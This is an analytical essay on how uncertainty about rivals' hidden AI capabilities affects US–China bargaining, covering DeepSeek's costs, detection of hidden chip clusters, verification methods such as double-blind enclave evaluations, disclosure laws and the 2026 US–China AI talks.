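heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported that the first figure appeared in Nature. Epoch AI derived the third from DeepSeek's own account. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took about 180,000 chip-hours, at roughly $2 an hour. These numbers were plausible for a model of V3's design, and Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated them. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that DeepSeek openly said its published cost of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. The American agencies call that cost misleading because it also excludes the value of the distilled data.

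DeepSeek was efficient, though less so than the headlines suggested. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, but its figure for o1 is a guess. Users paid about a thirtieth as much for R1 as for o1, mostly because OpenAI charged a much larger markup. In early 2025 Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American laboratories in efficiency. If the guess about o1 is right, a government using o1 to judge what R1's compute could achieve would have been wrong by a factor of ten, or about 13 months in the earlier table. Reading DeepSeek's papers would have removed much of that error.

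By June 2025 opinion in Washington had reversed, and The Japan Times (2025) reported a growing conviction there that DeepSeek's abilities were exaggerated and relied heavily on American technology. A senior official also said that the company had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The number of chips it had was always uncertain. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but SemiAnalysis believed that it had access to about 20,000, some of them shared with the hedge fund that owns it. If so, anyone who judged the company's computing power by that training run would have underestimated it by another factor of ten, even before considering its algorithms.

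## What a rival can detect and what it can be shown

Anyone who judged DeepSeek by the chips in one training run may have missed most of its computing power. A government with satellites and spies should do better. In the monthly example, B only needs to know A's lead to within about five and a half months to make a safe offer, or about 2.8 months if A advances at twice the old pace. B could try to reach that precision by watching from outside, or A could deliberately show it evidence.

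### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to be unable to find it. It starts with Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

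A rival cannot tell where the chips are just from knowing who owns them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for very large sites.

A million chips in one place would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would be very hard to hide. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The table gives the size of each site in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

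| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an outsider could see | Chance of detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |

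Cooling equipment can reveal the larger sites. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower on a building that small is unusual, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images detected every site above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

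The result also depends on how much access the other state allows. Satellites need no permission. Aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records would help if the power company handed them over, but a state could keep a site out of them by generating its own power. Even in those records, a steady load of 10 megawatts doesn't stand out much, because several hundred known data centres draw at least that, as do many cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical works. If a state deliberately hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

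Suppose B knows that A has 1.12 million chips, and A might have another million hidden. A's compute could then be 1.9 times what B thinks, a difference of roughly 3.6 months of progress at the growth rates used earlier. That would add only 0.064 to W, too little to endanger the deal by itself. But this estimate treats a country's chips as one pool, when in practice many companies share them. A secret project that used all the hidden chips would have nearly 500 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

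### Why missiles were easier to count

American intelligence once made a much larger mistake about a rival's strength and later corrected it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American analysts predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief in a "missile gap" by boasting about production. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

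In August 1960 an American satellite returned its first usable film. By September 1961 the official American estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers had fallen to between 10 and 25, and the true number was about four. A month later a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, made it clear in a speech that the United States was well ahead, and Khrushchev then knew that his bluff about Soviet missile strength had failed.

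Satellites could settle the question because the first Soviet intercontinental missile was enormous and needed a large, recognisable launch pad close to a railway. Once the Americans had photographed enough of the railway network without finding many pads, they could be fairly sure that there were few missiles. The photographs therefore set an upper limit on the number of missiles as well as a lower one.

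Photographs of data centres don't give an upper limit on AI capability in the same way. A building looks the same whether the chips inside are running last year's model or next year's. The American companies with the best unreleased models don't need secret sites, because they can train and use those models in known data centres. A complete map of the world's chips would still leave B uncertain about methods, as chip counts always do, and it wouldn't show what A had done with its chips since its last release.

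The correction also took four years. If AI progressed at twice its old pace, B's information would be too old to bargain on after about three months.

### Small experiments and large staffs

Research is harder to see than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. But a state that wants the full benefit of its secret research eventually needs a cluster big enough for a rival to notice.

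Developing an advanced AI model also takes many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to the first Gemini models, not including many of the staff who build and maintain data centres. Any of them might reveal their employer's capabilities to a foreign government, whether for money, from conviction or by accident. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

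These methods are old, cheap and ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team. AI is also reducing the number of people a secret project needs. Scher expects that a covert project may soon need only chips, because copies of a model will do the research.

In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that powerful models in wide use leave traces in the economy. A rival could estimate the models' capabilities from the jobs they take over. The two important uses that may leave few traces, AI research and cyber operations, are the ones B has most reason to worry about.

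### Testing a model without seeing it

If B cannot see enough from outside, A could let it check some things directly. Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues describe dozens of ways to do this. They are mainly concerned with whether a state obeys agreed rules, but B would need much of the same evidence to estimate p. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, B would have to check four things:

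- A's declared computing work was what A said it was.
- The models A declared have the properties A claimed.
- A's known data centres are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
- A has no large clusters that B doesn't know about.

To do so, B could use security features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and its own spies. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could get round the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. They also note that the system is only as strong as the weakest of the four checks, because a cheat would choose to evade that one.

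Engineers have already tried out a version of the second check on a commercial model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way to test a secret model with secret questions. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Between two states, the procedure would go like this:

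1. A prepares its model and the code that runs it. B prepares its questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. One of them rents a computer with a secure enclave. That side can switch the computer off, but has no other special power over it.
3. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave. A and B each compare this with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to use.
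4. Both upload their material in encrypted form. Either side can black out parts of its code, but those parts may use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
5. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever is supposed to receive it, and shuts down.

B gets a score but no access to the model. A never sees the questions, so it cannot train a model to answer them.

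Google tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which audits AI companies, tested it with unused questions from a private safety benchmark, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time that one organisation's proprietary model of this class was tested in an enclave on another's closed benchmark. The encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing cost. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main source of delay.

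The trial relied on more trust than two rival states would have. Google would have found it too hard to rebuild the model's software entirely from open components, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it. Google's own services signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. AVERI's staff graded the model's answers themselves, so they saw more than a final score. Trask and colleagues say the method is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against a user. Beijing would have to worry that Washington could order an American cloud company and chipmaker to do so.

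The hardware is another weak point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several successful attacks on Intel's earlier enclaves and concludes that enclaves on AI chips still need research before governments can rely on them. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 flaws in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. If AI chips had a flaw that software couldn't fix, replacing four million of them could cost about $120 billion.

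Baker and colleagues also describe a less elegant method that relies on guards. B supplies and guards a small set of computers and runs the test on them. A controls the room, searches people as they leave and blocks every signal except the agreed result. Each side then relies on its own precautions, but A still has to let B run its best model on B's machines.

### Proving that there is nothing better

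Even a perfect test measures only the model that A chooses to submit. A high score proves that A has at least that much capability, but a low score proves very little, because A may have submitted an old model or the test may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

In the ten-month example, suppose A submits a model that proves a lead of six months. B then knows the lead is between six and ten months, so W falls from 0.18 to 0.072 and the deal is safe. If A proves a lead of two months, W falls only to 0.144 and the risk of failure is still 31 percent.

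That calculation assumes that B infers nothing from A's decision to stop at two months. If B were sure that A wanted to look as strong as possible, it could conclude that A had nothing better to show, and most of the uncertainty would disappear. But A may prefer to look weak, as China did in Korea in 1950. B then cannot tell whether A is two months ahead or is ten months ahead and hiding it.

Tests are much more useful to a state that wants credit for its strength than to one that wants to calm a frightened rival. If B is thinking of attacking because it suspects that A is about to finish a far stronger system, A needs to prove that no such system exists. Scher says that nobody can yet put an upper limit on what a given AI model can do, and that testing is useless against a model whose existence is secret.

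A could try to prove that it has no stronger model by accounting for its chips. If B can verify what nearly all of A's computers did over the past year, and the unexplained remainder is too small to have trained a stronger model, then A probably doesn't have one. This requires all four checks above, including the search for hidden clusters.

Suppose A runs 100,000 chips for six months and B can account for 90 percent of their work. The missing tenth is about 44 million chip-hours, more than 16 times what DeepSeek used for V3's main training run. But a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to only about 13 months of progress, so a model that A trained from scratch on the missing tenth would probably be weaker than the ones it trained openly, unless A had also found much better methods. Partial accounting would therefore give B a rough upper limit on how capable a model A could train from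 scratch in secret. It would not stop A from secretly improving a model that had already passed its test, since that needs far less compute.

Tighter accounting will need equipment that does not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that would record the traffic in and out of a cluster so that both sides could check it later. Scher and Thiergart imagine an AI system, trusted by both states, that would read everything and report only whether it had found a violation, but someone would first have to build one that neither side could trick.

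*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and others, describes how test results might reach a rival. An international body would test declared models. Member governments could learn which tests it ran and receive a summary of the results, but they would get no access to a model unless its owner agreed. The draft cites as a precedent START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty under which the two superpowers shared the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because a company can test a new AI model without anyone outside knowing, while a state could hardly test a long-range missile without the other noticing the launch.

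Inspectors with a right to search could help reveal what a rival cannot detect from outside. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the other state may not refuse. Scher notes that no government has ever used this right, so the convention gives little idea of how two nuclear powers would behave if one demanded to search the other's laboratories.

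### What governments at home find out

Some governments already require AI companies to tell them about models that the public cannot use. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has nearly the same rule and also requires developers to register with the state.

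*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that these laws reveal less than they seem to. Some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" inside its own business, which neither law defines. Companies send summaries without the test data behind them, and neither state can check whether the summaries are accurate. The summaries also describe risk rather than capability, so a company could truthfully report a low risk of catastrophe from a model months ahead of anything on sale.

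The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies for a detailed report when they put a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for models that stay inside the company, European regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. Regulators would also hear about serious incidents. The code tells companies to reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but each company decides what counts as material, and a long series of small improvements might never trigger a reassessment.

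The American federal government can see more, but only briefly. Nolan reports that officials presented a voluntary review framework to AI companies in August 2026, under which companies were to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early versions. A model that a company never means to sell might therefore never go through the review. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which foreign governments can test for themselves.

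Very little of this is public. The June order behind the framework allows officials to classify the tests that determine which models it covers, and it leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company could not take part in a joint test with China.

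In the same month as the order, the US government showed that it could also cut off foreign access to a model. Just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, the company's most advanced models. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the controls unprecedented.

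By 27 June the government had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models. OpenAI had agreed to let officials screen the users of its own new model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned to public use on 1 July.

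Controls like these stop a rival from testing a model it could otherwise have tested, so it has to guess again at what the model can do. An interruption of two or three weeks makes little difference to W, since A gains at most about 0.03 in that time, even at twice the old pace. A six-month ban would bring back the whole problem. China learned from the ban that Washington took the models seriously, but the official complained about how Anthropic had dealt with weaknesses in a model, which is a poor guide to how strong the model was.

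### Evaluators inside the laboratories

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more intrusive approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One of his principles for American legislation would place evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", as *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it. Anthropic had already started voluntarily in September, when it announced that it was giving outside evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

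Amodei's reason for wanting such evaluators applies to every kind of disclosure in which the company writes the report. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in an essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). An evaluator who works in the building, reads internal messages and can see what the chips are running might notice a model that nobody had mentioned, which no test can do. Embedded evaluators would make a better model much harder to hide, though they would not prove that the company had none.

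They would do this for the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978, as Scher notes, and they report to Washington. A different organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency, has the job of reassuring foreign governments about nuclear plants, and Amodei's plan has no obvious counterpart to it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) complains that Amodei's essay says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

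### Whether any of it reaches a rival

Almost none of the required information is meant to leave the country where the company reports it. California exempts the reports from its public records law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a company's incident reports may go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. A foreign government would have to steal the reports or wait for a redacted public version like the one Anthropic published in August.

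Rules of this kind could make a rival's uncertainty a bigger obstacle to a deal. If A's government knows no more than B about what A's companies have, the two can bargain on the same average estimate. Once the companies report in confidence, A's government knows the true figure but B does not. In the ten-month example, that raises the risk of failure from zero to 44 percent, just as a developer's secret tests do.

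There is still a case for such rules, because a government that knows nothing about its own companies' models can believe their exaggerations and demand more than its rival will concede. It also cannot show a rival what it has not seen. Even without the rules, a government probably learns a good deal informally, and B will assume that it does.

If governments shared what they learn, the existing timetable would be almost frequent enough. Even at twice the old pace, an accurate capability report every three months would keep the risk of failure to 7 percent or less, and monthly reports would bring it to zero. The reports would have to measure capability instead of risk, and B would have to believe them, so someone B trusts would probably have to help prepare them.

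The closest precedent for this is Singapore's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which a government institute put its own secret questions to a closed American model. But the questions were about harmful content in Singapore, not cyberattacks or AI research, and Singapore is not a rival of the United States.

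## What the US–China talks of 2026 show

In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks about AI after a two-year gap. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. They reached a few modest agreements, and the talks did not break down. These talks are the only current negotiation between AI rivals in which observers might see whether hidden capability gets in the way of a deal.

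### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The previous official talks, in 2024, went badly, partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader conversation, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). That year the two governments did declare that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to try talks again. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that China had announced an AI dialogue without giving a date and that the United States had issued no similar statement.

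American officials hoped for at least one round of talks on AI alone before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Above all, they wanted a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. But in July, Chinese officials were still asking what the agenda would be, partly so they could decide whom to send. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a condition for any "substantive" discussion, posted on 30 August by Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Nine days later, American agencies published their accusations about distillation.

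The separate round never took place. Instead, AI became one item in trade talks around 20 September between Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese announcement used the term "artificial intelligence" instead.

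Bessent said in a November speech that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also said the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they discussed superintelligence but did not go into what it meant. The next day Bessent gave more detail in a television interview, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, then spoke only of "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. Trump added that he and Xi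 would work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | The leaders agreed to it in September, and officials were still setting it up in November |
| Regular AI dialogue | The leaders agreed to it in September and promised another round in November |
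| Humans in military decisions | The leaders agreed on this in November, by Bessent's account |
| Joint safety measures | Trump said the two sides would work them out |
| Working group with power to negotiate | The United States wanted one, but neither side announced one |
| Advanced chips | No agreement |
| Slower AI development | Both governments rejected the idea in September |
| Tests of each other's unreleased models | Not among the announced results |

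The balance of capabilities matters little for the items the two sides agreed on. A government would want a warning about a runaway AI system whether its rival was two months ahead or ten, so B does not need to know p to accept a hotline. The balance matters far more for chips and for limits on development, where the two sides agreed on nothing. Uncertainty about the balance could produce this pattern, but so could several other causes.

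### What Chinese officials feared about Mythos

On 4 August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were increasingly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos, a model they knew of but could not officially use. According to the extract in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, the sources were "people familiar with the matter" who asked not to be identified because the subject was sensitive. That description leaves open how many people spoke, how senior they were, and which government they worked for. Outlets in several languages repeated Bloomberg's report, so their coverage adds no independent evidence.

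The officials reportedly feared that models like Mythos could become offensive weapons, and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. Now Finance's *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器*, a Hong Kong summary, adds that Beijing wanted a "win-win" result from the coming talks and had no immediate plans to act against American developers, but was preparing possible responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese companies.

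Neither complaint is that Beijing doesn't know how strong Mythos is. This matters because uncertainty about the model and fear of its use have different remedies. If Chinese officials were unsure of the model's abilities, a score from a test they trusted would help. If they already believed it was a powerful weapon and feared that the United States would use it, the score would only confirm their fear, and they would need a believable promise or time to repair their own networks. Access to Mythos would help in both cases, since Chinese engineers could measure the model and use it to find flaws before an attacker did. The request for access therefore doesn't reveal which worry was greater.

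The timing suggests that the officials were worried mainly about a capability they already knew about. By August, outsiders had seen detailed test results for Mythos, and Fable 5 was back on sale. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) calls Fable 5 the consumer version of Mythos. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its services, but Deccan Chronicle notes that the ban does not seem to have stopped them effectively. Albergotti also reported, citing one unnamed person, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos itself. If the suspicion was right, some people in China may have known the model quite well.

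Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, stated as fact in an essay published on 13 September that "certain countries" could now use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. The essay is better evidence of official Chinese thinking than the Bloomberg report because he put his name to it, though an intelligence chief has reasons to stress foreign threats.

There is less evidence of real uncertainty, and it is older. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published around the May summit, one speaker reported conflicting accounts from people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some officials reportedly dismissed Mythos as one more cyber tool, while others seemed shaken. Officials who could not test a model might well split like this, but these officials might instead have agreed about what Mythos could do and disagreed about how well China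 could defend itself.

Mythos is an awkward test of the theory because Anthropic had announced it. The models that would add most to B's uncertainty are those B has never heard of, and officials cannot complain by name about a model they have never heard of. A lack of complaints about secret models is therefore only weak evidence that nobody in Beijing worries about them.

### What Washington does not know about Chinese models

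Some Americans also thought their government knew too little. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argued in July that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument would be weak if American agencies already knew these things. The alarm in Washington over Kimi K3 later that month also suggests that policymakers were less sure of the balance between the two countries than they had thought.

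Serving officials sounded more certain. They complained mostly about distillation and cyberattacks, which they said they had already detected. In November Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. American testers can also examine most leading Chinese models, but they cannot easily tell how well Chinese developers would do without American models to copy.

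The former officials' argument could also discourage China from taking part in talks. If American negotiators expect to learn about China's vulnerabilities, their Chinese counterparts have a reason to stay away or say little. American officials are similarly suspicious of unofficial meetings between academics and retired officials, and allege that China sends spies to them. Coe and Vaynman described this problem for weapons inspections, and it seems to affect even talks. China has also long resisted two-way negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind, and it would have the most to hide in those fields.

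### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations could account for such limited results, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Main obstacle | What the two governments should do |
|---|---|
| Private information | Disagree about who is ahead or by how much, ask for access or tests, and discount each other's statements |
| Commitment | Agree on the balance but distrust promises about later behaviour |
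| Trade and export controls | Make progress on AI when they make progress on tariffs and chips, and stall when those talks stall |
| Domestic politics and bureaucracy | Delay over who may negotiate, and avoid terms that would look weak at home |

### Agreement about who is ahead

Both sides treat the United States as the leader. "We're leading China in AI," Trump said in September, when he rejected a slowdown. Many in China saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt by the United States to keep its lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

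The size of the lead is less clear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts it at eight months and adds that China believes it can close the gap. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* gives an estimate that China has a seventh of America's computing power. At the growth rates used earlier, a sevenfold difference corresponds to a lead of about 11 months. In the monthly example, the difference between eight and 11 months is 0.054, which is too small to prevent a deal.

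Some Chinese observers seem to think the American lead is less secure than Americans do. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacks Anthropic's advice that Washington adopt tougher measures to slow Chinese AI. The two countries may also be measuring different things. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer, while Americans concentrate on developing the most advanced models. If so, a month's lead at the frontier may be worth less to Beijing than to Washington.

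So the record fits the private-information explanation poorly on which country is ahead, and only slightly better on the size of the lead. But two governments can agree on a best guess and still be very uncertain about it. Suppose both put the American lead at eight months. China could make a safe offer if it thought the true figure was between six and ten months, but not if it thought the figure could be anywhere from three to 13. Public statements may reveal a government's best guess, but they usually don't reveal the range around it.

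These statements may not even reflect the speakers' best guesses. Trump has political reasons to exaggerate America's lead, and Chinese newspapers have reasons to play it down. Nearly all the public evidence about the talks consists of such statements, which speakers can make without giving anything up.

### Requests for access and discounted warnings

If private information were the main obstacle, one would also expect the two sides to ask for tests. Chinese officials came closest when they reportedly asked about access to Mythos. Yuyuantantian's demand for disclosure and audits concerned whether American companies followed the same rules, not how capable their models were. Its writers also wanted both governments to draw the line between real security threats and mere competition, because they suspected Washington of using safety to contain China. The American plan for a technical working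 group might eventually have led to shared tests, but neither side announced any.

The two sides discounted each other's statements. Amodei called for a global slowdown on 12 September and advocated tighter limits on China's access to chips and chip-making equipment. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering".

This reaction could do harm even if Amodei was sincere. When a company head warns that AI is becoming dangerously powerful, the warning is also evidence of what the company's models can do. If Chinese officials treat every such warning as a tactic, they ignore that evidence and remain more uncertain than they need to be. Amodei made this more likely by combining his warning with a request to restrict China. However, even officials who knew the balance perfectly would have distrusted his motives, so the episode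 also fits the commitment explanation.

### Promises about later behaviour

Leading American officials talk as if they expect a large shift in power. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said in September. Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this expects a shift far above Powell's threshold of 0.11 and would find it hard to trust any promise from a rival that might win.

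Restraint in cyberspace is especially hard to promise because both sides openly attack each other. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported in May that both countries were testing frontier models for offensive cyber operations. The National Security Agency was already trying out Mythos. When reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he said Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too." Neither leader hid the attacks from the other, but this openness did not make a promise to stop them more credible.

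Chinese distrust often concerns what Americans would do with their lead. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described his fears. Liu did not doubt that Anthropic could build the most advanced AI, but he did not trust it or OpenAI to supply that AI openly and cheaply to everyone. He expected AI to match his programming skills within a year, but he went on building it because other companies would do so anyway. One engineer cannot speak for a government, but Chinese officials have expressed a similar worry that safety talks are a pretext for preserving America's advantage.

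The commitment explanation fits less well in one respect. In Powell's model, the side that expects to grow weaker may act early to prevent the shift. The United States, however, restricted its rival's chips while ahead, and China prepared responses only in case Washington moved first. American leaders may fear losing the lead later, but a country that simply wanted to win a commercial race would also restrict chips.

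### Trade, chips and the question of whom to send

The trade dispute between the two governments is a more ordinary explanation for the delays. In August, they were imposing economic restrictions on each other, as The Star's *Will latest trade ‘speed bump’ slow China-US ties* (2026) reported, and AI talks were stalled. When the governments finally discussed AI, trade officials did so during trade talks. China has often asked for looser chip export controls as a condition for discussing AI at all.

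However, this explanation does not easily account for the agreement in November. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres, yet Xi and Trump agreed on guardrails three days later. Perhaps the guardrails were too modest for China to gain much by withholding its agreement. China may also need American chips less than it did. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence. An adviser to the Chinese government said that Beijing might no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chips, because its laboratories had released a series of impressive models since April.

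Bureaucracy also seems to have mattered, because several Chinese agencies oversee AI and American officials have trouble working out whom to negotiate with. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier dialogue, complains that China's "scripted" diplomacy doesn't suit a subject as new and fluid as AI. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks the Communist Party might create a "leading group" on AI, which would centralize decisions. On the American side, Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

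After that summit, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named three threats to the improved relationship: the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington. On this record, trade and bureaucracy best explain the slow timetable, and distrust of future behaviour best explains the lack of stronger terms. Private information may have contributed to both, but it has the least direct evidence.

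### How much one negotiation can prove

That ranking should not carry much weight. Suppose an observer begins by thinking that private information and commitment are equally likely to be the main obstacle, then learns that both governments agree on who is ahead. Such agreement might be 90 percent likely if commitment is the main obstacle and 60 percent likely if private information is, since a government can know that its rival leads without knowing by how much. The chance that commitment is the main obstacle then rises only from 50 to 60 percent. These probabilities are guesses, but it is hard to find anything in the 2026 record that would justify a much larger change.

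The talks also did not reach the bargaining that the theory describes. Neither side publicly offered the other a share of anything that depended on the balance of AI capability, so neither could refuse an offer as too low. Outside observers cannot tell whether uncertainty discouraged both sides from making such an offer or whether they never considered one.

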